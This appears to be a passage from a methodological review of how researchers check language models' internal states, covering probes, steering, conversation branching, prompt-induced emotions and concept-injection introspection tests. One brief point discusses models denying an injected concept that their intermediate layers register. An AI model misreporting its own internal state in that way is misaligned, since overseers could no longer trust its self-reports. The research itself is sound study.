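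Among combinations with a significant positive association, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings at Prior and 13.6% at Post. Selecting only significant results inflates both figures. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% at Prior and 8.4% at Post.

Comparing Prior with Post is not enough, because single-token readings could differ from averages over a whole response. But Start and Next are also single-token readings, and their associations were as weak as those at Prior, or nearly so (0.02 to 0.14 at Start and −0.02 to 0.04 at Next). The stronger association therefore appears only after the rating question.

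The question also came with a large shift in the probe scores, a median of 3.1 standard deviations between Post and Next. A question about the length of the last response, which didn't mention feelings, came with the same median shift. Readings at Start and Next, one turn apart with no rating question in between, had a median correlation of 0.50. Between Post and Next, the correlation was 0.12 with the emotional question and 0.15 with the one about length.

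Martorell and Bianchi also tested whether the timing of the question was the problem. They asked how the model had felt while writing its last response instead of how it felt "right now". This raised the association with Prior by only 0.03 to 0.05 for interest, focus and impulsivity, and not significantly for wellbeing. The association also didn't increase with model size, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, in either the Llama or the Gemma family.

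### Does the question change the state?

Text added to the end of a conversation doesn't alter the vectors these models have already computed for earlier tokens. The readings at Prior therefore stay the same, and the model can still use them when it answers, whereas a person can't consult a feeling that has passed. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking the question perturbs the state, but in one sense it can't. The "displacement" is a difference between two new tokens, one that follows a rating question and one that follows an ordinary message.

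Those two tokens also differ in what the model is about to write, which is a few sentences at Next and a single digit at Post. The probes may be sensitive to that difference because of how the researchers built them. They told the bored model to keep its responses minimal, the interested model to "elaborate with energy", and the impulsive model to favour quick action and minimal deliberation. A model preparing to write one digit might therefore look bored and impulsive to the probes whatever its state.

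The shifts mostly fit this explanation. Averaged over the models, the interest score fell by 5.3 standard deviations after the emotional question and the impulsivity score rose by 3.0. All six questions, including those about length, the formality of the last response and the user's mood, shifted the average scores in the same directions and by similar amounts. All six used the same template, which asked only for a number from 0 to 9. If emotional content were causing the shifts, the questions about length and formality should have caused smaller ones.

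Adding two conditions would help separate the explanations. One is an arithmetic question with a one-digit answer, and the other is a question about happiness that asks for a sentence. If the format is responsible, the arithmetic question should shift the scores and the happiness question should not. The existing data can't show which explanation is right, and the paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the probes at Post may mix the emotional state with the model's representation of the rating.

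The same problem affects the association at Post. The model computes the rating from the token that the probe reads, so any overlap between the probe's direction and the upcoming digit would produce a correlation. For each of the four states, the probe's reading after the question about length hardly predicted the rating of that state, with associations of 0.01 to 0.07. This would happen if each question produced its own state, but also if each reading partly reflected the number the model was about to output.

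Some information from the conversation reaches the token at Post. The correlation across conversations between the rating and the probe's reading at that position rose from 0.14 in the first turn to 0.30 in turns 7 to 10. The correlation should not have changed with the length of the conversation if the question had replaced everything before it.

Whichever explanation is right, these ratings are a poor check on the model's state while it wrote its response, and so is a probe score at Post.

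### Steering before and during the question

The weak association at Prior comes from ordinary conversations, in which the states may not vary much. Steering can produce larger differences. When Martorell and Bianchi steered along a probe throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and significantly in the wrong direction in two. Between negative and positive steering, the rating changed by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other states.

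Steering along random directions of the same length sometimes moved the ratings as much as steering along the probe. The researchers tried 20 random directions in each of two Llama models, and the probe had a larger effect than all 20 in four of the eight combinations. In the smallest Llama model, a random direction changed the focus rating by up to 3.96 points, while the focus probe changed it by −0.03. So a change in a rating under steering is weak evidence that the model was reporting the intended state, unless the experimenter has compared it with the effect of random directions.

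The researchers also varied when they steered Llama 3B. The table shows the change in the rating, in points, between negative and positive steering.

| State | Steering throughout | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

For three of the four states, steering that stopped before the question had almost no effect on the rating, even though it had moved the probe score over the preceding response by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation. A researcher who saw only the ratings would probably have concluded that the manipulation had failed.

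The probe score is a circular check here because the steering and the probe used the same direction. The judge's verdicts are better evidence, since they showed that steering along these directions changed the tone of this model's newly written responses. In the timing experiment, however, the conversation text was fixed in advance, so the model could not write anything sadder or happier to refer to later. The simplest interpretation is that the steering changed the model's activations, but the rating question was insensitive to the change once the steering had stopped.

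Ferrara's question about sadness also came in a new turn, after the steered task and answer, so his null result could have the same cause. Asking while the steering is still on is a different test, because the steering can then directly affect the answer.

### Which state does the rating follow?

A rating of happiness should follow the happiness probe more closely than the probe for focus or impulsivity. Even at Post, the rating followed its own state's probe most closely in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Assigning the probes to the states at random within each model would have produced about 8 such matches. In Llama 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

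Ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23. Probe scores did not, averaging −0.10 at Prior and 0.02 at Post, so the four probes were not simply versions of one measure. The similarity between two probe directions explained only about 3% of the variation in how strongly a rating followed another state's probe. The ratings may be correlated because the answers share some influence, such as a general tendency to give high numbers.

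The models also gave similar ratings to themselves and to the user. The association between a model's rating of its own state and its rating of the user's state was 0.27 to 0.38, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for its rating of "the assistant", which is the model itself in the third person. Some of the overlap could be real, since a pleasant conversation may affect both parties, but a model that rates the mood of the whole conversation would produce the same pattern.

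A happiness rating may rise after a manipulation because of a change in interest, in the general mood of the text or in how the model uses the scale. Asking for several ratings, including one of the user and one unrelated to feelings, would reveal some of these other causes.

### Asking in a copy of the conversation

Martorell and Bianchi could compare so many questions at the same point because they asked each one in a fresh copy of the conversation up to that turn, never in the original. They call this method, which is a form of branching, a measurement replay.

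Branching prevents the check from affecting later turns or the main outcome. The experimenter can ask the model how it feels in one copy of the conversation and have it bargain in another. Both copies start from the same activations, so the experimenter can match the two results. With people, the question would have to come before or after the bargaining. Asking each question in its own copy also prevents one from influencing the next, so the experimenter doesn't need to vary their order.

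Copying a conversation also makes the four-group design much easier. An experimenter can run copies with and without steering, and with and without the check left in the text before the outcome. If the model's responses are sampled at random, the copies will also differ by chance, so each condition needs many runs. This is practical with small models. The whole study involved about 290,000 replays and generations and, with exploratory runs, took roughly 225 hours of computing on two workstations.

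Branching doesn't prevent the question from affecting its own answer. In every copy, the model still reads the question before it produces the rating, as it did for the results at Post. Only a measurement that adds no text, such as a probe at Prior, avoids this problem. Branching also can't restore a state that has faded by the time the copy begins, or make an insensitive question more sensitive.

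### Reading the layers before the answer

The layer where a reading is taken can matter as much as the token. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer open-weight model, could detect a concept injected earlier in the conversation. They added a direction for one of nine concepts, such as "bread", "fear" or "truth", at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed, empty reply. They then removed the steering and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was identical with and without the injection, so only activations left over from the first exchange could change the model's answer.

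By default, the model denied the injection. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then examined the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts vectors from earlier layers into word probabilities using the model's final step. The difference between injected and uninjected runs first appeared around layer 48. It was greatest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" under injection approached 100%, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

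Changing the prompt made the final answer more sensitive without any change to the manipulation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model can access its earlier states and summarizing Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without. Under the original prompt, a "no" is practically as likely after a successful injection as after none, so it carries practically no information. With the document, a "no" is about 1.65 times as likely without an injection as with one (0.992 / 0.601). If success and failure seemed equally probable beforehand, a "no" raises the probability of failure to 0.62. A "yes" is more informative because it is about 50 times as likely with an injection as without one.

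A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the results well. Injection changed the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points under this framing. Random noise of the same strength raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept directions. But on four questions that rest on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points, and under several prompts it exceeded the shift on the question about injection. So some of the effect may come from uncertainty rather than detection.

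The intermediate layers also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. The model had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so an inclination to say "fear" would not have produced the right digit. The researchers measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer, which would be 0 bits for guessing and 3.17 for perfect identification of nine concepts. At layer 62, the mutual information was 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 with the document. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, and with it the model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

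These results show that a trace of the injection survived and that later layers could use it. It is less clear that the model detected the injection and then suppressed the answer. A logit lens probability comes from an unfinished computation, and the last layers may correct it as well as suppress it. Lederman and Mahowald object that identifying the concept from such readings shows only that the effects of steering persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, or that claims to have them are unlikely continuations of its training text, but they tested neither idea.

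This pattern may explain why the ratings in Llama 3B hardly responded to earlier steering. Martorell and Bianchi computed those ratings from the final layer, and a trace of the steering could have weakened before reaching it. The two studies used very different models and questions, so this explanation needs its own test, with readings from the intermediate layers at the token where the rating begins.

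A prompt that improves the check in one model can make it much worse in another. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen raised the false positive rate to 97% and lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The positive control and the sham runs therefore have to use the same model and prompt as the experiment they support.

The experimenter also has to justify the choice of layer. In Qwen, a logit-lens reading at layer 45 would have been after the last injected layer but before the signal appeared, and one at layer 64 would have been after most of the signal had disappeared. Information that seems absent at one layer can reappear at a later one. Reading every layer avoids missing the signal but increases the risk of a false positive. The experimenter can avoid both problems by using known injections to choose the layer, much as Sion used only the control task, and then testing only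 that layer on new runs.

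## States induced by prompts

When an experimenter tries to change a model's internal state with text alone, there is no added vector to trace through the layers. Experimenters usually judge whether the manipulation worked from what the model writes, and they can mistake a failed manipulation for a successful one, or the reverse.

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten characters, all played by one language model, who spent a week in a residential facility under an authority figure. The situation became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. In one condition, every character received an extra instruction of about 200 tokens to protect vulnerable people, keep reasoning ethically under pressure and refuse to take part in harm. In the other, no character received it.

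As a manipulation check, Fukui counted protective keywords in the characters' speech and divided the count with the instruction by the count without it. A model passed if the ratio was above 1.2. Before the last of his four studies, he screened new models with three pilot runs per condition. GPT-4o-mini passed. A Qwen model failed, and he replaced it with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which passed. In the main experiment, with ten runs per condition, both of the models that had passed failed in both languages.

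| Model | Ratio in English | Ratio in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (earlier studies) | 2.41 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 1.17 | 0.99 |

The paper's limitations section says that the check failed in all three models, which conflicts with the figures for Llama.

The change from pass to fail may be due to chance. A ratio based on three runs per condition is noisy, and replacing a model that fails with one that passes favours lucky results. The instruction may never have increased protective language in these two models.

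### What the failed check could mean

Fukui thinks the instruction affected the models, but not in the intended way. His main evidence is a composite index of "collective pathology". To compute it, he standardizes the shares of remarks containing private thoughts, sexual content and protective language, then adds the first two and subtracts the third. In English, the instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's index by 1.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 2.38). Protective keywords were equally common with and without the instruction in this case, so the fall must have come mainly from the private-thought and sexual-content components.

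The index also fell in the other three combinations of model and language, but by amounts that chance could easily explain. There is therefore reasonable evidence that the instruction had an effect in only one of the four combinations. Fukui concedes that he can't fully rule out the rival explanation that the instruction didn't influence these models.

The keyword count may also have been too insensitive. Fukui acknowledges that it misses protective remarks phrased in words outside his lists. Another keyword measure in the same experiment gave a wrong result for a new model, GPT-4o-mini. The model often used the Japanese word "minasan", meaning "everyone", and the software counted the ending "-san" as a reference to an individual. Correcting this changed the model's ratio of group words to individual words from 1.4 to 1,555.

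Testing whether the instruction had any effect would have separated Fukui's explanation from the rival one. A judge who didn't know the conditions could read the conversations and guess which groups had received the instruction. If the judge did better than chance, the instruction had some effect. If the judge did no better than chance but could tell the Llama conversations apart, which would serve as the positive control, the instruction probably had little or no effect. The judge could then rate how protective each remark was, whatever its wording, to show whether any effect was the intended one. Fukui published the conversation logs, so this would require no new simulations, although ten runs per condition might be too few to reveal a small effect.

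### Three criteria for an induced emotion

In Fukui's study, the check failed but may have been wrong. The check used by Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* passed without measuring the model's state.

The researchers asked each model to describe, in about 100 words, an imagined scene that would make it feel a given emotion, without naming the emotion. One model's scene for anger was about a friend who loses a job after months of hard work and is replaced by someone who contributed nothing. They then asked a model to rate the emotion in the scene on two scales, valence (from −1 for very unpleasant to +1 for very pleasant) and arousal (from 0 for calm to 1 for highly activated). They repeated this 40 times for each of four emotions in six small models.

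Ho and colleagues set three criteria for a successful induction:

- Strength is the distance between the average rating for an emotion and a neutral point with valence 0 and arousal 0.5.
- Distinguishability is the smallest distance between any rating for one emotion and any rating for another.
- Concentration is the average distance of the ratings from their own centre, so a lower number is better.

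| Emotion | Strength | Spread (lower is more concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.849 | 0.210 |
| Anger | 0.761 | 0.132 |
| Anxiety | 0.724 | 0.150 |
| Sadness | 0.516 | 0.183 |

The experiment used anger as its main emotion because it was strong and concentrated. It excluded two models, Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, because some of their ratings for anger and sadness were identical, giving a distinguishability of zero.

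This criterion was strict because 40 ratings for each emotion give 1,600 pairs between any two emotions, and one pair of identical ratings is enough to produce a zero. In a second check, models sorted the scenes into the four emotions by name. Gemma3-4B had no mismatches, while GPT-oss-20b, which the researchers kept, had the most, at 7.5%. Gemma's scenes for anger and sadness were evidently different, but the two rating scales did not capture the difference.

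Another weakness of the strength scores is that the rating prompt included reference points, such as a valence below −0.5 and an arousal above 0.8 for a story of anxiety or panic. A model that classified the story and copied the matching reference point would produce a strength of at least 0.58 for anxiety, 0.73 for joyful excitement and 0.50 for calm loss. The measured strengths for anxiety, happiness and sadness rank in the same order and are not much higher than these minimums. Anger had no reference point of its own, so this objection applies less to its score.

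### Reading the words instead of the state

The larger problem is that the prompt asked for the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion", so the ratings show that the models wrote angry stories. Three people also sorted 80 of the stories and on average named the intended emotion for 95% of them. They did this without contact with the models, so their success can't be evidence about a model's state.

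Asking a model about its own state is an unreliable check on whether a prompt induced that state if the prompt is still in the conversation, because the model can answer from the prompt's words whatever its state. Ho and colleagues cite *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Ben-Zion et al., 2025) as confirming that models' answers to standard emotional questionnaires change with the induced state. If the inducing text was still in the conversation, its wording alone could explain that change.

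When a measure echoes the prompt's wording, its false-positive rate rises. Suppose a frightening story raises the anxiety score in 98% of runs when it changes the model's state and, through its wording alone, in 95% of runs when it doesn't. A higher score is then only 1.03 times as likely after a successful manipulation as after a failed one, so it raises the estimated probability that the manipulation worked from 50% to 51%.

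Sham runs without a story would not reveal the problem, because they contain no frightening words for the model to echo. The false-positive rate has to come from a text that contains such words but gives the model little reason to adopt the emotion, such as an encyclopedia entry about panic. If that text raised the score in only 30% of runs, a higher score after the story would raise the estimate from 50% to 77%.

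Probe scores can also reflect the content of the prompt. Emotion directions such as those of Sofroniew and colleagues track the text the model is processing, so a high fear score after a frightening story may mean only that the model has represented the story correctly.

### Self-report and indirect measures compared

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares direct and indirect measures of the same manipulations. Its benchmark, PsySET, adapts six tasks from research on human emotion. Two are self-reports, one multiple-choice and one in free text. In the other four, the model completes word fragments, recalls words from a list of positive and negative words, invents a personal memory, and interprets an ambiguous situation.

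The researchers scored the two word tasks by how close the chosen words were to the target emotion. They used GPT-4o to name the emotion expressed in the free-text self-reports, memories and interpretations, and combined the results into one success rate. They changed the models' emotions by prompting, steering and fine-tuning. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with fluency rated from 1 to 5.

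| Manipulation | Open-ended tasks | Multiple-choice self-report | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, medium intensity | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering at all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Steering at layers 16 and 17, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

The plain instruction and the all-layer steering worked almost equally well on the open-ended tasks. An experimenter who used only the multiple-choice question would have concluded that the instruction worked perfectly and the steering failed completely.

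Some of the difference probably arises because the instruction tells the model which emotion to express, so the model can pass the multiple-choice question by selecting the option that matches. Steering supplies no words to copy, yet steering at two middle layers scored 98.6%, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that steering every layer disrupts the model's consistency, even in tasks as simple as reporting its emotion. But the two steering methods also used directions built from different texts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the layers or the directions made the difference.

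A ceiling effect also hides differences between prompts. All six prompts that the paper highlights scored 100% on the multiple-choice question, but their success rates on the open-ended tasks ranged from 74.6% to 87.3%.

The researchers found a similar gap when they changed personality traits by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models scored well on a personality questionnaire but did less well when they had to respond to situations or when a classifier judged personality from their writing. The researchers warn that success on multiple-choice tests can overstate the effect on behaviour.

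Indirect measures are harder to pass by repeating a word from the instruction, but a model can still pass them by following the instruction. A model told to be angry can complete fragments with angry words and invent angry memories. The instruction stayed in the system prompt, the block of text that sets up the conversation, while the model did all six tasks. The open-ended scores therefore show that the effect extends well beyond one question, but not that it would outlast the instruction.

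### How long an emotional prompt stays decodable

A state can affect later behaviour only if it lasts until then. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) measured how long the emotion of a user's message remains readable in a model's activations while the model writes a reply.

They first built a collection of about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, some real and some rewritten or generated by a model, each labeled with one of six emotions or as neutral. They then trained small neural networks as probes to predict these labels from the activations of Qwen3 and Llama models. At the last token, probe accuracy for Qwen3-4B rose from 14% at the input, which is chance, to 72% halfway through the layers and 80% three-quarters of the way through.

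In the persistence test, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B received emotional messages and wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. A probe was trained on activations from random points in the replies and tested at positions from 0 to 400. The emotion of the original message remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, and joy, surprise and disgust faded faster.

The probe's target was the user's emotion, and at token 300 the model can still attend to the user's message. The signal therefore need not be a state the model has maintained since the message. The reply's text also hints at the emotion, because advice on handling an unfair boss suggests that the user was angry. A classifier given only the reply's text up to the same token would show how much of the probe's success could come from those words.

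The replies also give a reason to doubt that the models adopted the emotions they encoded. Without a system prompt, Qwen3-4B answered angry messages in an angry tone only 18% of the time, although anger was among the emotions that stayed readable longest. A probe that detects anger far into a calm reply is more likely to be detecting the user's anger than the model's.

The system prompt "You are very emotional" changed Qwen3-4B's tone without matching it to the user's. The model replied sadly to 95% of sad messages, but 85% of its sad replies were to messages that weren't sad. Testing it only on sad messages would have made it look highly responsive to the user's sadness.

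Zhang and Zhong also compared the probes with asking the models to name the emotion in a message. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, named it correctly 51% of the time, against 72% for the probe. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 79% and 81%. Some of the probes' advantage comes from training on labelled examples, which the models weren't given when asked. Even so, a small model's wrong answer is weak evidence that it failed to register the emotion.

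Another model produced the labels, and its mistakes limit how accurate any of these measures can appear. In one of the paper's examples, the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" has the label "sadness".

### Removing the inducing text

The most direct way to prevent an echo is to delete the inducing text before measuring, but this can guarantee a null result. Suppose an experimenter gives one copy of a model a frightening story and another copy a dull one, then gives both the same paragraph. If the experimenter deletes the stories and reruns the model on the paragraph alone, both copies process identical text and produce identical activations. Every check will then show no difference, however strongly the story affected the model.

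If researchers delete the instruction that induced a state before measuring the state, something has to preserve it. Text that the model wrote under the instruction can do this. For example, Martorell and Bianchi deleted an instruction to respond happily, then probed the responses the model had already written. This removed the instruction's words but left the happy wording of the responses.

Stored activations can also carry a story's effect. The experimenter could keep the vectors that the model computed for the fixed paragraph after each story, then block later tokens from attending to the story. Only the stored vectors would then differ between conditions, because the visible text would be the same. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the same principle when they injected a concept during an earlier exchange and left the text unchanged. A difference in the answers would show that the paragraph's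 vectors held a trace of the story. That trace might be only information about the story, such as that it was frightening, rather than a state that affects behaviour more widely.

### Neutral text of equal length

A control condition with no text can't separate the effect of the emotion from the other effects of reading a story. In the gambling experiment by Ho and colleagues, the models in the neutral condition only played the game. The models in the anger condition first had an exchange in which the user asked how they were feeling and they answered with the story. Any difference between the conditions could come from the anger, the subject of the story or the longer conversation.

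A neutral story of equal length, placed in the same exchange, would control for length and format. Matching the events would also help. For example, the friend could change jobs without any injustice, so that both stories are about work. In Fukui's experiment, a 200-token instruction about something harmless, such as the layout of the building, would similarly show whether any long instruction lowers the index.

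A neutral story lacks the prompt's emotional words, so comparing against it can't show whether the model is only echoing them. To test for that, the experimenter also needs a text that contains those words but gives the model little reason to adopt the emotion, such as an encyclopedia entry. A manipulation that changes the model's state should have a larger effect than either text.

### Measuring on an unrelated task

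A model can't pass a test by repeating the story if the test is unrelated to the story. One such test is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Ho and colleagues used as their main outcome. The player chooses repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a turn but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a turn and make money overall. The score is the number of choices from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. An earlier study by De Vries and colleagues found that a happy mood made human players improve sharply in the early rounds.

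Ho and colleagues tested four models, each with three ways of organizing its memory and reasoning during the game. They compared anger with the neutral condition on four measures of performance, which gives 48 comparisons. Two were statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce.

This null result is hard to interpret. The check had confirmed only that the stories were angry, so the models may never have entered an anger-like state. The scores were also noisy, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The score was lower under anger in 9 of the 12 settings. In one setting it was 7.6 points lower over the first 40 rounds, on a scale from −40 to 40, and the difference wasn't significant.

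Other results suggest that the story had some influence. In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, the anger story made the model settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier. In the corresponding version of GPT-oss-20b, it made the model settle later. The researchers looked at these patterns after finding no general effect, so the patterns need to be confirmed on new runs. There was also no neutral story for comparison, so any effect could have come from reading a story at all rather than from its anger.

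The models learned to choose better decks over time, so the score can detect learning, but the task has no positive control for emotion.

An experimenter could reduce this uncertainty by giving the questionnaire, the probe and the gambling task after the same story, each in a separate copy of the conversation. All three would then be repeated after the neutral text and after the encyclopedia entry with emotional words. If only the questionnaire and probe results changed, and by as much after the encyclopedia entry as after the story, the likely explanation would be that both measures were picking up the emotional words in the text. If the gambling changed only after the story, and in a direction the experimenter had predicted, that would be better evidence that the story had induced a state with effects beyond repeating those words.

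## Can models report a change made inside them?

Prompt studies are hard to interpret because the model may just be repeating what the prompt says. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged. The experimenter also knows what they added, where and how strongly, so they can mark every answer to "did something change?" as right or wrong. This makes self-report a detection test, in which they can measure how often the model misses a real change and how often it reports one that never happened.

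### Concept injection

Lindsey first published a test of this kind in 2025. He told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their networks, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To get a direction for a word, he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about that word, and subtracted the average for other words. He added this direction to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

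Another model judged the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the tested model answered coherently, claimed to detect an injected concept, named the concept, and made the claim before mentioning it. The last condition excludes cases where the model learns of the injection by reading its own output. In one such case, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then changed its answer.

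The 20% success rate of Claude Opus 4.1 refers to trials that met all these conditions. Lindsey's production models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, which puts their true rate of false claims below about 3%. A correct claim is therefore strong evidence of an injection. A failure to make one is weak evidence against an injection, since it raises the probability of no injection only from 0.50 to 1 / (1 + 0.80), or 0.56, if the two seemed equally likely beforehand.

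In some trials where the model failed to report an injection, the injection had clearly worked. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

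### A push towards "yes"

Steering may simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO".

Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 lower than "NO", giving "YES" a probability of about 2% if only those two answers count. The strongest injection at the earliest layer narrowed the gap by 3.19, raising the probability to about 32%. Counting any narrowing of the gap as a detection gave an accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection narrowed the gap by 3.22 when the model was asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the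 shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detections were entirely due to a general push towards "yes".

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small open models. Stronger injections pushed the models harder but didn't make them any better at detecting injections.

Lindsey had also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions under injection and found no increase in "yes" answers. But he counted only answers, so this control could have missed an effect too small to change them. If an injection adds 3 points to the score of "yes" on every question, it will flip an answer where "yes" starts 2 points behind but not one where it starts 8 points behind. "Yes" probably starts much further behind when the question is whether people can breathe underwater than when it is whether a thought has been injected. Control questions should therefore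 have about the same starting odds of "yes" as the question about injection, or the experimenter should record the scores, as Hahami and colleagues did.

The yes-or-no question was useless as a check on Llama, but the model beat chance when it had to choose between sentences, a task where a general push towards "yes" can't help. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

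Both abilities depended on injecting the vector in the first few layers. For injections at layer 11 or later, the model located the altered sentence no better than chance. Hahami and colleagues traced the signal through the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. After an injection at layer 2, every head in layer 3 shifted its attention towards the altered sentence, but the right answer did not emerge until about layer 20, and the injected vector was fading in the meantime. An injection at layer 20 also changes the activations, but leaves the model too few layers to turn the change into an answer.

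The altered sentence may attract attention, so the model might favour its number in answer to any question. Asking which sentence is shortest, with the same injection, would test this. If the model still chose the altered sentence, its answer would show that the manipulation had an effect, but not that the model recognized it as a manipulation.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. At the best layer for naming the concept, the rates were only 13.9% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their true false-positive rates could be as high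 as about 10% and 6%.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify it, and guess a common, concrete and pleasant word. If a model reports "sadness" after an experimenter injects sadness, the experimenter should therefore check how often it gives that answer when they inject something else.

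A model may also name the concept correctly because the steering directly makes it say the word, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Morris and Plunkett use the term causal bypassing for cases where an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state being reported. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before Qwen began its answer, correct naming fell sharply, but detection was much less affected.

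Visible text also improved naming more than detection. In Lindsey's procedure, the model's first reply to the explanation is "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the concept word, which raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. They take this as evidence that naming and detection are separate processes. But since both rates rose, the result shows that naming relies on the text more than detection does, not that the two are fully separate.

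Steering pushed Qwen towards answering "yes". At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald then concentrated on layers where this bias was low, but even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Detection rates at those layers were higher than the rates of such false claims, so the bias explains some of the detections but not all of them, and the share it explains is unknown.

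### Scoring reports with d′ and AUROC

Because models differ in how readily they say yes, the experimenter has to compare reports from altered runs with reports from sham runs. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara uses two measures for this. Let H be the hit rate, the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of sham runs in which it does. Then

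d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, and a rate of 84% has a z of about 1.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen sham run, counting ties as half. A value of 0.50 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

If a model reports a change in 84 of 100 altered runs (H = 0.84) and 50 of 100 sham runs (F = 0.50), its d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.50) ≈ 1 − 0 = 1. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a "yes" and a randomly chosen sham run gets a "no", plus half the probability that both get the same answer. The first probability is 0.84 × 0.50 = 0.42 and the second is 0.50, so the AUROC is 0.42 + 0.25 = 0.67. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC always equals 0.50 + (H − F) / 2.

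A model that reports a change in every run has a hit rate of 100%, but its d′ is 0 and its AUROC is 0.50. z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%, so Ferrara replaces them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of runs. With 100 runs of each kind, the highest possible d′ is z(0.995) − z(0.005) = 5.15.

### Ferrara's controls

Ferrara tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In each measurement, the model processed an ordinary benchmark item, such as an arithmetic problem, once normally and once with an alteration, usually to the residual stream at layer 16. Ferrara's software can set activations to zero, scale them, add noise or replace them. He then asked the model whether the computation had changed, how confident it was, where the change was, and what kind of thing had changed.

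Four comparisons tested other explanations for a correct report.

| Comparison | Procedure | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sham run | Same item and questions, no alteration | The model reports a change whatever happens |
| Impact-matched random control | A random direction, scaled to disturb the output as much as the alteration does | The model notices disturbance in general |
| Text-only control | An unaltered copy sees only the visible text | The model infers the change from the text |
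| Alteration lifted before the question | The model processes the question normally | The alteration distorts how the model reads the question |

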